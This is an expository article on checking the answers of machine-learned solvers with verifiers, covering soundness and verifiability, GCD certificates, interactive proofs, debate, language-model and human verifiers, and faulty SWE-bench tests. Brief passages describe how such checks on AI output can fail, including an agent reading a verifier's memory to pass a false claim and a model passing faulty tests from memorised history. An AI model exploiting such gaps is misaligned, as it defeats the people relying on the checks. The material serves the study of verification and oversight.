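# Machine-learned solvers with checked answers: soundness on every input, correctness on typical ones

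## Two guarantees: right on typical inputs, sound on every input

A machine-learned solver is a trained model that outputs an answer to a given instance of a problem. A small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can learn to compute greatest common divisors, and large language models answer algebra questions and write formal proofs of theorems. The solver learns its procedure from examples, so its developers seldom have a proof that it works and judge it by its score on test questions. Some researchers therefore have the solver prove each answer to a verifier, a checking program that people write by hand and can analyse mathematically. The combination has one guarantee about typical inputs and another about every input, and the two apply to different parts of the system and rest on different evidence.

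### A good score and a single answer

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem through a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question he cannot solve. The model answers 42. Bob knows that it scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. Should he believe this answer?

The score helps Bob less than it seems to. Suppose the model always fails on questions that involve some construction, and 100 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions involve it. If the model answers the other 900 correctly, it scores 90%. A second model that fails at random on one attempt in ten, whatever the question, could also score 90%. Bob cannot tell from the score which of the two he is using. He also does not know whether his question resembles those in the benchmark. He could ask for an explanation, but a model can explain a wrong answer fluently or fail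 to explain a right one convincingly.

Users of ordinary software are in much the same position. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) point out in *Certifying Algorithms* that someone who runs a program usually cannot know whether a bug has corrupted the output. They propose that the program deliver, with each output, an easily checked proof that the output is correct. This also works for a trained model, except that the model supplies a valid proof only some of the time, whereas a correctly written program of this kind always does.

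### Correctness

The ground truth F is the function that gives the correct answer F(x) for each input x. If an input can have several correct answers, or none, F is a relation instead. The input distribution μ is the probability distribution from which training and test inputs come. For greatest common divisors, F(212, 159) = 53, and μ might be a distribution over pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000.

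The correctness of a solver M is the probability that it answers a random input from μ correctly. M is α-correct if

Pr[y = F(x)] ≥ α, where x comes from μ and y from M(x).

The solver may be random, so the probability covers its randomness as well as the choice of input. Bob's 90% estimates α for whatever μ the benchmark's makers had in mind. Because the input x is a random variable in this formula, the formula gives no guarantee for a particular x.

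### Completeness and soundness

A verifier V is an efficient algorithm that takes an input x and a claimed answer y, examines a proof that y is correct, and accepts or rejects. The prover supplies the proof. In the systems discussed here, the prover is usually the solver itself, which first outputs y and then tries to prove it correct. The proof may be a certificate, which is a single message that V checks without asking questions. It may instead be an interactive proof, in which V asks the prover randomised questions over one or more rounds and judges the replies. The notation ⟨V, P⟩(x, y) denotes V's verdict after interacting with a prover P on the claim that y is the answer to x.

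Completeness is the property that some honest prover can get every correct answer accepted:

there is a prover H such that, for every x, Pr[⟨V, H⟩(x, F(x)) accepts] = 1.

Soundness is the property that no prover can get a wrong answer accepted, on any input, except with small probability:

for every prover P, every x and every y ≠ F(x), Pr[⟨V, P⟩(x, y) accepts] ≤ s.

The soundness error s is the largest probability with which V can accept a wrong answer. In both lines, the only randomness comes from V and the prover, not from an input distribution. The bound holds for each x separately, including an x chosen by an adversary.

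Neither property is useful alone, since a program that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound with s = 0. Amit and colleagues also require V to run in polynomial time and to use less computation than the honest prover, because a verifier with enough computing time could ignore the proof and compute F(x) itself. They place no limit on dishonest provers, which may have unbounded computing power and access to V's code.

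### The running example: a certificate for the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two positive integers is the largest integer that divides both. Take the claim GCD(212, 159) = 53. A verifier could confirm it by running Euclid's algorithm from the start, but then the prover would have contributed nothing. Amit and colleagues use a cheaper one. It asks for a certificate of two integers z₀ and z₁, known as Bézout coefficients, and accepts a positive integer y if

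- z₀·212 + z₁·159 = y, and
- y divides both 212 and 159.

The certificate here is (1, −1). The first check gives 1·212 − 1·159 = 53, as claimed. The second check passes because 212 = 4·53 and 159 = 3·53, so the verifier accepts.

Both checks are necessary. Suppose a prover claims that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 106 and sends (2, −2). The claim passes the first check because 2·212 − 2·159 = 106, but it fails the second because 106 does not divide 159. If a prover instead claims that the GCD is 1, the claim passes the second check because 1 divides every integer. But no certificate can make it pass the first, because 212 and 159 are both multiples of 53, so every sum z₀·212 + z₁·159 is too, and 1 is not. The restriction to positive y is also necessary, because −53 = −1·212 + 1·159 would otherwise pass both checks.

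In general, let g be the true GCD. Because g divides both inputs, it divides any sum of their multiples. The first check therefore ensures that g divides y, so y is at least g. The second check ensures that y is a common divisor, so y is at most g. An answer that passes both checks must therefore equal g. This argument holds regardless of who sent the certificate or how they found it, and it doesn't involve chance, so the verifier has soundness error s = 0.

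Completeness holds because an extended form of Euclid's algorithm finds suitable coefficients for every pair of positive integers. For 212 and 159 it takes only two divisions, since the first leaves the remainder 212 − 159 = 53, which divides 159. Paradise (2026), in the MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models*, uses the example GCD(92, 78) = 2 with the certificate (−11, 13). Euclid's algorithm takes five divisions to find this GCD, while the verifier checks it with two multiplications, an addition and two remainders, as it does for any pair.

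### Where a soundness error comes from

Interactive proofs, and the idea of tolerating a small chance of error, go back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985). The paper contrasts proofs written down in a book with proofs "explained in class", where the listener may interrupt with questions. Its first example shows how a verifier can catch a lying prover without being able to solve the problem itself.

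A number x that shares no factor with a modulus m is a quadratic residue if some square leaves the same remainder as x on division by m. Modulo 7, the residues are 1, 2 and 4. The prover claims that x is not a residue, which nobody knows how to decide efficiently for a large m of unknown factorisation. The verifier picks a random number r and secretly flips a coin. On heads it sends r², and on tails it sends x·r², both modulo m. The prover must say how the coin fell. If the claim is true, r² is a residue and x·r² is not, so a prover with enough computing power is right every time. If the claim is false, both messages are random residues with the same distribution, and the prover can do no better than guess. One round therefore has soundness error 1/2, and n independent rounds have soundness error 2⁻ⁿ, which is below one in a million for n = 20. The verifier relies only on its own coin, so,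 as Goldwasser and colleagues remark, it need not trust or even know the prover.

Their definition lets the honest prover fail with a tiny probability as well, and *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) likewise requires only that an honest prover succeed with high probability. Amit and colleagues adopt the stricter version given above, in which the honest prover succeeds with probability 1.

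### Verifiability

Completeness concerns an ideal prover, and a trained model is not one. It will output some wrong answers, and it will bungle some proofs of right ones. Classical theory is silent about provers that are almost honest, so a separate quantity has to describe how well the model does. Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum supplied one in their 2024 preprint, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). The verifiability of a solver M is the probability, over inputs from μ, that V accepts its answer and proof:

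ver(M) = Pr[⟨V, M⟩(x, y) accepts], where x comes from μ and y from M(x).

If ver(M) is at least β, then M is a β-Self-Proving model with respect to V and μ. The formula depends on the ground truth F only through V, so anyone with the verifier and some inputs can estimate verifiability without knowing the correct answers.

| Property | Belongs to | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the verifier | every input, given an honest prover |
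| Soundness | the verifier | every input, every wrong answer, every prover |
| Correctness | the solver | inputs from μ, on average |
| Verifiability | the solver, relative to V | inputs from μ, on average |

If the inputs change, say from pairs of numbers below 10,000 to pairs of hundred-digit numbers, the solver's correctness and verifiability may drop sharply, and anyone relying on them has to measure them again. The GCD verifier remains sound because the argument for its soundness doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. It also remains sound if someone retrains the solver or replaces it with one built by a hostile party. The solver may no longer be useful, though, since the verifier never accepts an answer, right or wrong, from a solver with verifiability zero.

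*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) draws the same distinction among guarantees for AI outputs generally. In selective prediction, a model abstains on some cases, and a statistical bound limits its error rate on the cases it answers, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled data behind the bound. A soundness bound limits the chance of accepting each false claim, without averaging over tasks, but somebody must justify it from the structure of the problem. That justification took one short paragraph for the GCD, but it is mostly missing for the verifiers that developers have used in large-scale training, which Paradise notes "have rarely been provably sound".

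### From verifiability to correctness

A solver that often convinces a sound verifier must often be right. To see how often, write c for the solver's correctness. V accepts in two kinds of case, when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The first contributes at most c to the verifiability, even if V accepts every right answer. The solver gives wrong answers with probability 1 − c, and V accepts each of them with probability at most s, so the second contributes at most s(1 − c). Hence

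β ≤ ver(M) ≤ c + s(1 − c).

Since s(1 − c) is at most s, this gives c ≥ β − s, the bound that Amit and colleagues state. Paradise sets it as an exercise in terms of failure rates: with verifiability 1 − ε and soundness error δ, correctness is at least 1 − δ − ε. Solving the inequality for c without throwing anything away gives a sharper bound,

c ≥ (β − s)/(1 − s).

The simpler bound subtracts s as if V could accept a wrong answer on every input, but this can happen only on inputs the solver gets wrong.

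With β = 0.9 and s = 0.01, the simple bound guarantees correctness of 0.89 and the sharper one only slightly more, about 0.899. With β = 0.9 and s = 0.5, as after a single coin flip in the 1985 protocol, they give 0.4 and 0.8. If β = 1, the sharper bound gives correctness 1 for any s below 1, because V would reject some of the solver's answers if any were wrong. For the GCD verifier s = 0, and both bounds reduce to c ≥ β. When β is no larger than s, neither bound guarantees any correctness, since V might accept the answers of a solver that is always wrong just as often.

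These are still statements about averages over μ. For the one answer in Bob's hand the relevant fact is soundness itself: if 42 is wrong, V accepts it with probability at most s. (The share of accepted answers that are wrong is a different number, which depends also on how often the solver errs.)

### Why the converse fails

High correctness does not imply high verifiability. A solver could output the true GCD of every pair but always attach the certificate (0, 0). Its correctness would be 1 but its verifiability would be 0, because the certificate always produces a sum of 0, as in 0·212 + 0·159, while the GCD is positive.

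Real solvers fall short in a milder way, because an answer can be much easier to get right than its proof. Two large integers picked uniformly at random have GCD 1 about 61% of the time, so a solver that always outputs 1 is right on most such pairs. The coefficients that prove the answer differ from pair to pair, and one wrong digit invalidates the proof. In the experiments of Amit and colleagues, one small transformer gave the correct GCD for 98.8% of test pairs but proved it for 60.3%.

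The dependence can fail in the other direction on individual questions, where a solver that is often wrong may still give checkable proofs of the answers it gets right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (a 2026 paper) raises this as a realistic case against definitions of checkability that have correctness built in. Such a solver has low correctness, but its verifiability is nearly as high as its correctness allows.

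McConnell and colleagues observe that when the check fails, either the answer is wrong or only the certificate is. If a solver claims GCD(212, 159) = 53 and sends the certificate (1, 1), the verifier computes 212 · 1 + 159 · 1 = 371 and rejects, although 53 is correct.

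## Choosing a verifier and knowing what its guarantee covers

The GCD verifier is short because Bézout's identity relates the answer to the inputs in one line of arithmetic. Few problems have such an identity. For the others, the solver's builder has to find a check, starting from the claim to be verified, and may have to settle for one with a weaker guarantee.

### Stating the claim

Soundness is a guarantee about wrong answers, so the builder first has to decide which answers are wrong. Two numbers have only one GCD, but a logical formula may have thousands of satisfying assignments, and a road network may have several shortest routes between two towns. When an input can have several right answers, the ground truth F is a relation, and soundness only requires V to reject answers outside it. For completeness, the builder can require an honest prover to prove every right answer or just one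 for each input. Proving one is enough if the solver is free to choose which right answer it gives.

In some tasks a near miss will do. Amit and colleagues take the example of counting primes, where the input is an integer x below 10⁹ and the answer is the number of primes up to x. Under the plain definition of correctness, an answer that is off by 3 is as wrong as one that is off by a million. To relax this, they choose a loss function ℓ(x, y), which gives each answer a penalty between 0 and 1, and a threshold λ. A solver M is (α, λ)-correct if

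Pr[ℓ(x, y) ≤ λ] ≥ α, where x comes from μ and y from M(x).

For prime counting, the penalty is |y − F(x)|·10⁻⁹, or 1 if y is above 10⁹. Someone who can tolerate an error of up to C sets λ = C·10⁻⁹. There are 25 primes up to 100, so with C = 2 the answers 23 to 27 count as correct.

Under this definition, the verifier must reject every y whose penalty exceeds λ, except with probability s. Amit and colleagues prove their theorems only for the exact version. Checking a sharp boundary can take a lot of computation, since a verifier that must accept 27 and reject 28 has to determine the count almost as precisely as before. Builders can often reduce that computation by leaving a gap, for example by requiring acceptance for errors up to C and rejection for errors above 2C, with no promise in between.

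### Certificates

Once the claim is fixed, the simplest kind of proof to look for is a certificate. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats a certificate as an interactive proof with a single round. NP is the class of problems whose true claims all have certificates that V can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is the standard example. To prove that a formula in true-or-false variables is satisfiable, the prover sends an assignment of values to the variables, and V substitutes them and evaluates the formula.

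A claim that something is the best possible needs a certificate that rules out anything better. Suppose water flows from s to t through four pipes: s→a with capacity 5, a→t with capacity 2, s→b with capacity 2 and b→t with capacity 9. A solver claims that the largest possible flow is 4. The prover sends the set {s, a} and a flow of 2 units through a and 2 through b. V first checks that no pipe carries more than its capacity and that whatever enters a or b also leaves it. It then adds up the capacities of the pipes leading out of the set, a→t and s→b, and gets 2 + 2 = 4. All the water must leave the set through these pipes, so no flow can exceed 4. Such a set is called a cut, and by the max-flow min-cut theorem every network has one whose outgoing capacity equals the largest flow, which gives completeness.

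Certifying that a formula has no satisfying assignment is harder. Programs that search for assignments commonly justify this answer with a proof in a format called DRAT. The proof is a list of clauses that the checker adds to the formula one by one, after confirming that each addition cannot turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. The list ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Take the four clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b) and (not a or not b). The proof first adds the clause (a). To confirm it, the checker assumes that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false, so a must be true. With a true, the other two clauses contradict each other in the same way, so the checker accepts the empty clause. Each step is easy to check, but a proof may need a great many steps. Nobody knows a proof format in which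 every unsatisfiable formula has a proof of polynomial length, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

Lean and Dafny cover a much wider range of claims. Lean is a proof assistant. A person states a theorem in its formal language, the prover supplies a formal proof, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks every inference. Dafny is a programming language in which the specification is written alongside the code. The prover supplies annotations such as loop invariants, which are statements that hold each time a loop repeats, and an automatic tool tries to use them to prove that the code meets the specification. Neither system is complete in the strict sense, because some true statements have no proof in Lean's logic and Dafny's tool can run out of time on a correct program.

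### What program checkers and certifying algorithms contributed

Checking outputs one at a time is older than learned solvers. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without multiplying the matrices. Given n × n matrices A and B, the prover sends only the claimed product C. V picks a column vector r of random zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for computing AB by the schoolbook method. If any entry of C is wrong, A(Br) and Cr differ with probability at least 1/2.

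Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this kind of test into a general notion, the program checker, in 1989. A checker judges a program's output on x by running the same program on other inputs that the checker chooses. With high probability, it passes a program that is right on every input and reports a fault if the output on x is wrong. Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own running time, excluding its calls to the program, to grow more slowly than that of the fastest known algorithm for the problem. Amit and colleagues require a verifier that needs little computation, because otherwise the prover would be pointless. Blum and Kannan's limit also keeps the checker from solving the problem again in the same way, which could repeat the same mistake.

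A program checker assumes that the program is a fixed function, whose reply to one query does not depend on earlier queries. This assumption does not carry over to language models, because a chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far. Amit and colleagues allow for this dependence. A check that catches errors by comparing replies across queries may therefore fail against a chatbot, and it needs a new proof of soundness.

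McConnell and colleagues' certifying algorithms avoid the repeated calls by returning a certificate with each output. For example, a program that decides whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges can return the drawing if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it can return a subgraph of one of two types, since every graph with no such drawing contains at least one of them. Designers of certifying algorithms have worked out certificate formats for many problems, and a learned solver can use them unchanged because the checker's result doesn't depend on how the certificate was produced.

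### Graph non-isomorphism, round by round

Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other, and such a relabelling certifies that they are isomorphic. Shu and colleagues point out that nobody knows a general certificate of non-isomorphism that V could check efficiently. V can instead verify non-isomorphism through an interactive proof with the same structure as the 1985 protocol for quadratic residues.

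Let G₀ be a path through four vertices and G₁ a star, in which one vertex is joined to the other three. Both graphs have four vertices and three edges. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and each round goes as follows.

1. V secretly flips a coin to choose b = 0 or b = 1, shuffles the labels of G_b at random, and sends the resulting graph H.
2. The prover replies with a guess b′.
3. If b′ ≠ b, V rejects. Otherwise V starts the next round with a new coin and a new shuffle, and after k successful rounds it accepts.

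Suppose the first coin gives b = 1, and H has the edges 3–1, 3–2 and 3–4. Vertex 3 has three neighbours, which happens only in the star, so the prover answers 1. In the second round b = 0, and H has the edges 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. No vertex has three neighbours, so the prover answers 0. If the claim is true, H is a copy of only one of the two graphs, so a prover that can decide isomorphism answers correctly in every round.

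Now suppose the claim is false, and G₁ is the same path as G₀ with different labels. Random shuffles of G₀ and G₁ then have the same probability distribution, so H carries no information about b, and b′ equals b with probability exactly 1/2 whatever method the prover uses. V flips a new coin in each round, so the soundness error after k rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, as in the 1985 protocol. Shu and colleagues require a soundness error of at most 2⁻²³, about 1 in 8.4 million, for the protocols in their benchmark of language-model agents.

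This bound holds only if the prover cannot see V's random bits, though it may read V's code. A software agent that can inspect the memory of the process running V could pass every round of a false claim. Extra rounds also make a trained prover more likely to fail on a true claim. If it answers each round correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it gets through 23 rounds only about 79% of the time.

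### Honest provers that run in polynomial time

Interactive proofs exist for every decision problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that is probably much larger than NP. Most of these proofs are hard to use because of the computation the honest prover must do. In the protocol above, it has to decide graph isomorphism, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. In the general construction, its work can grow exponentially with the size of the input. This is acceptable in classical theory, where only the existence of a proof matters. But a trained model does a limited amount of computation for each reply, so if every honest strategy takes exponential time, no amount of training will give the model high verifiability on large inputs.

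In a doubly-efficient proof, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define it, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time. Dishonest provers may still have unlimited computing power. The central construction is due to Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. It applies to computations that a circuit of S gates and depth D can carry out, provided that the circuit is regular enough for a small program to generate. The depth is the length of the longest chain of gates that have to wait for one another. For an input of length n and a soundness error of 2^(−σ), and leaving out logarithmic factors,

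- the prover's time is polynomial in S and σ,
- the verifier's time is about σ(n + D), and
- the number of rounds is about D.

How much work V saves thus depends on how much of the computation can run in parallel. With n = 10⁶, S = 10¹² and D = 1,000, most of the verifier's work is reading the input. If the same 10¹² steps had to run one after another, D would be close to S, and checking would take about as much work as computing.

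### Claims that rest on human judgement

Some claims include steps that no program can carry out. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract written by a language model, where a person has to judge whether each passage is correct. They model the person as an oracle, a function that V can query but not inspect. The aim is for V to check the whole computation while asking the person far fewer questions than the computation does. A 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which they cite, rules this out for computations in general. If the output depends on every answer, V has to check them all.

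Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computation. Let it ask ℓ questions on input x. It is ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same when someone changes at most εℓ of the answers. (Where later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition works those questions out again after each change.)

When all the questions depend on x alone, the prover carries out the computation and writes down all ℓ questions with their answers. It then gives an interactive proof of proximity that this list leads to the claimed output. In this proof, V reads only a few entries of the list and has to reject only lists that differ from every acceptable list in at least a fraction ε of places. V names the entries it needs, and the prover sends them. V then puts each of those questions to the person and compares the answers. Finally, the prover gives a doubly-efficient proof that these are the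 questions the computation asks on x. Without this proof, the prover could replace a question with one whose true answer supports the claimed output.

If the claimed output is wrong, robustness ensures that the true list is far from every list that would produce that output. A prover that sends the true entries therefore fails the proximity proof, and one that sends false entries fails either the comparison with the person's answers or the last step. The prover's total chance of success is at most 2^(−σ).

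V has to check O(σ/ε) judgements, meaning at most a constant times σ/ε, and this number does not grow with ℓ. For example, with simple random sampling, if at least 5% of the recorded answers must be false for the output to be wrong, 100 picks miss all the false ones with probability at most 0.6%, and about 270 picks reduce this to one in a million. When questions depend on earlier answers through d levels, the bound becomes roughly σd/ε. In a variant where the prover commits to the whole list with a hash before V picks the positions to inspect, V needs to check only O(1/ε) judgements, but soundness relies on a cryptographic assumption and holds only against provers that run in polynomial time.

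Robustness is a strong condition, and the basic contract example does not meet it. If a contract is acceptable only when all 1,000 of its passages are correct, changing one judgement can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority. With five people per passage there are 5,000 judgements, but three changed answers about one passage can still change the verdict. The computation is then robust only for ε up to 2/5,000, so 1/ε is at least 2,500, which is more than the 1,000 judgements needed to read the whole contract once. Accepting contracts with at least 90% correct passages fails too, because one changed answer can change the verdict on a contract at exactly 90%. The protocol is useful when acceptable and unacceptable inputs differ by many judgements.

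Debate, an older proposal in which two provers argue for opposite answers before V, does not need this condition. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes a result that, under suitable assumptions, debate can verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human queries. Chen and colleagues object to the assumptions, which include two equally able models, one of them truthful. Both approaches define correctness by the person's judgements. A robust computation can tolerate a few scattered mistakes, but if experts consistently misjudge some type of clause, the proof will certify the result of their misjudgement.

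### Language models as verifiers

Many questions have neither a certificate nor a known interactive proof, so developers use a second language model to check the answers. Hammond and Adam-Day study verifiers that learn from labelled examples, such as pairs of a specification and a piece of code. Training can minimise the average loss, which gives a verifier that is usually right on new pairs even if it accepts some incorrect code. Soundness requires a low worst-case loss, so that every piece of incorrect code has only a small chance of being accepted. With a finite set of examples, developers can directly measure the worst case only within that set.

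Hammond and Adam-Day also prove a limit on an earlier scheme in which prover and verifier train against each other. They construct a problem that has a valid proof system, and a game in which reaching equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for the prover and verifier to form such a system. The verifier can therefore settle on its best strategy in the game while the protocol is still unsound.

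Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, test an untrained pair of models on multiple-choice questions. One model, the prover, picks an answer and supports it with three to five sub-claims that can each be checked separately. The other, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest sub-claim, for at most 12 turns in the standard set-up. The system reports an answer with confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never revised it. Sedoc and colleagues disclaim formal soundness and judge the scheme by comparing the accuracy of these answers with that of the rest. They tested it on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions.

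| Benchmark | Prover and verifier | Accepted unrevised | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
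| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

Despite the 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 24 of Sonnet's 46 wrong answers. That 52% acceptance rate is the closest measure here to a soundness error, but it is only an average over 198 questions with a non-adversarial prover. GPT-5.4-mini was far stricter. It accepted about 2 of GPT-5.4's 44 wrong answers, but it also failed to accept 71 of the 154 right ones. With Sonnet as prover, a simple baseline of sampling eight answers and reporting one only when all eight agreed did better than the Haiku verifier at similar coverage. It gave 91.5% precision on 72% of the questions, but took eight model calls instead of about three.

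On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap in accuracy between accepted answers and the rest fell to −7.1 percentage points for Sonnet and Haiku, so accepted answers were less likely to be right than the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it could not assess at all. The gap was positive for two other pairs, at +4.3 points for Opus with Sonnet and +27.9 for GPT-5.5 with Gemini. But GPT-5.5 with Gemini was still wrong on 41% of the answers it accepted, and its gap on the 25 engineering questions was −24.3 points. Computing the gap requires knowing which answers were right, so Sedoc and colleagues seem mistaken in describing its collapse as a warning that requires no ground truth. A user who cannot check the answers sees the same "accept" verdict whether the gap is positive or negative.

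### People as verifiers

A person can follow a sound protocol and still make slips. Zhang and colleagues build those slips into the error bounds. If a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person executes it correctly with probability at least c, then the check as performed passes a false claim with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects after one failed check, and accepts once the product of these bounds over all the passed checks is at most a chosen level δ. The person then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the prover adapts its replies. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the prover replies adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. Each extra round lowers this guaranteed chance as well as the bound on accepting a false claim.

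How well this works depends on how likely one check is to expose a false claim. In Freivalds' test q is 1/2. With c = 0.95 the bound for each round is 0.525, and five passed checks bring the product to 0.04, below a target of δ = 0.05. If the prover always replies adequately, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least 0.95⁵, or 77%. Spot checks are much worse at finding one fault among many items, as with the contract. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule whose organiser checks one of J requirements at random in each round. A single conflict escapes each check with probability 1 − 1/J. For J = 20 and the same c and δ, the organiser needs 62 passed checks, about three times the number of requirements, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a faultless schedule drops to about 4%.

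Zhang and colleagues take the value of c as given, and model it as depending on effort, expertise and the mental load of the check. In their matrix example, which uses assumed loads, five random checks meet both error targets, but multiplying the matrices out with the same total effort does not. Their simulations used a language model in place of the human. They do cite experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues, in which each human judge saw a single step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

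### What soundness leaves out

A soundness proof guarantees that accepted outputs meet a formal specification, but not that the specification expresses what anyone wanted. For example, if a specification of sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, in Lean, a theorem with contradictory hypotheses is provable whatever its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues note the same risk for systems that translate informal mathematics into formal goals, since the formal theorem may differ from the informal one.

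Two OpenAI releases of machine-written mathematics differ in what they leave for people to check. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. Such proofs are hard to verify without expert review, and the company judged that at least five of the ten were likely correct. OpenAI supplied a Lean certificate for each result in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which followed in August 2026. A mathematician who trusts Lean does not have to follow those proofs line by line, but she still has to read each formal statement and every definition it uses, and decide whether it is the theorem that OpenAI announced.

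The program that runs may also differ from the verifier that somebody analysed. Amit and colleagues assume that a person proves soundness from V's specification, but a programming error can make the implementation unsound. This can happen to the GCD verifier in a language whose 32-bit integers wrap around, keeping only the remainder of each result on division by 2³². Suppose a prover claims that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 1, and sends the coefficients −1,944,890,851 and 1,944,890,851. The true sum of the products is −103,079,215,103, which is one more than a multiple of 2³², so the machine computes 1 and the verifier accepts a false claim. The same line of code is sound in Python, where integers have no fixed size. Such faults are easier to rule out in a ten-line checker than in a large one, which is a reason to keep a proof assistant's kernel small. Dafny users have more to trust, because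 Dafny's verdict depends on a translation of the program and on an automatic theorem prover.

Test suites are the verifiers that programmers use most, and they provide neither guarantee in full. Passing tests on some inputs proves nothing about the others, and a test can reject correct work. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. A model is given the report and the code, and its repair must pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests, the problem description or both in 59.4% of them.

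In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of one implementation. For example, the tests for one problem from the code-checking tool Pylint import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. One problem from the algebra library SymPy describes a single fault in a function, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

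The auditors chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. Passing a faulty test was not good evidence of skill either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it already knew the parameter from Django's release history.

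## Choosing the inputs the solver is trained on

Once the builder has a verifier, they choose the input distribution μ. A solver's verifiability is an average over μ, so it is undefined until μ is specified, and the same solver can score very differently under two reasonable choices.

Plain correctness also depends on the choice of inputs. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers to output the GCD of two numbers up to a million and scored each model on two test sets. One contained uniformly random pairs, and the other contained pairs chosen so that every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. A model given the numbers in base 60 was right on 95.0% of the random pairs but could find only 28 of the 100 GCDs. Two random numbers have GCD k with probability about 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for k = 1 and 15% for k = 2, so a few small GCDs account for most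 of the score on random pairs.

Test inputs should resemble those the solver will be given in use, because the score only measures performance on inputs like the ones tested. Training inputs can be different. A builder may add rare cases so that the solver is trained on enough of them, or favour inputs that are easy to learn from. Charton's experiments show that both can help a great deal, but that too many rare cases can ruin accuracy on common ones.

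### Which divisors a transformer learns

Charton's models receive each integer as a string of digits in some base B. When he trained a model on uniformly random pairs, its output for nearly all pairs with GCD k was the largest divisor of k that it had learned. Apart from a few small primes that appeared late in training, the divisors it learned were products of primes dividing B. In base 10, the model output 5 for pairs with GCD 15. By the same rule, it would output 1 for 212 and 159, whose GCD is 53.

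This is because a number's last digits in base 10 show whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 53. In base 210 = 2·3·5·7, the last digit shows whether it is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. For example, 212 has the digits 1 and 2 in that base. Its last digit is 2, so 212 is divisible by 2 but not by 3, 5 or 7.

The pattern also predicts the accuracy on random pairs. A model is right if no prime outside the base divides both numbers. A prime p divides both with probability 1/p², and multiplying 1 − 1/p² over all primes gives 6/π². Removing the factors for the primes in the base leaves

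accuracy ≈ (6/π²) / ∏ (1 − 1/p²), where the product runs over the primes p that divide B.

| Base | Its primes | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | GCDs correct, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% | 2 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
| 210 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 95.5% | 32 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 |

The formula assumes that the model also learns the powers of each prime. In base 210 it learned divisibility by 4 but not by 8, which accounts for the missing 1.5 points, since 8 divides both numbers in one pair out of 64.

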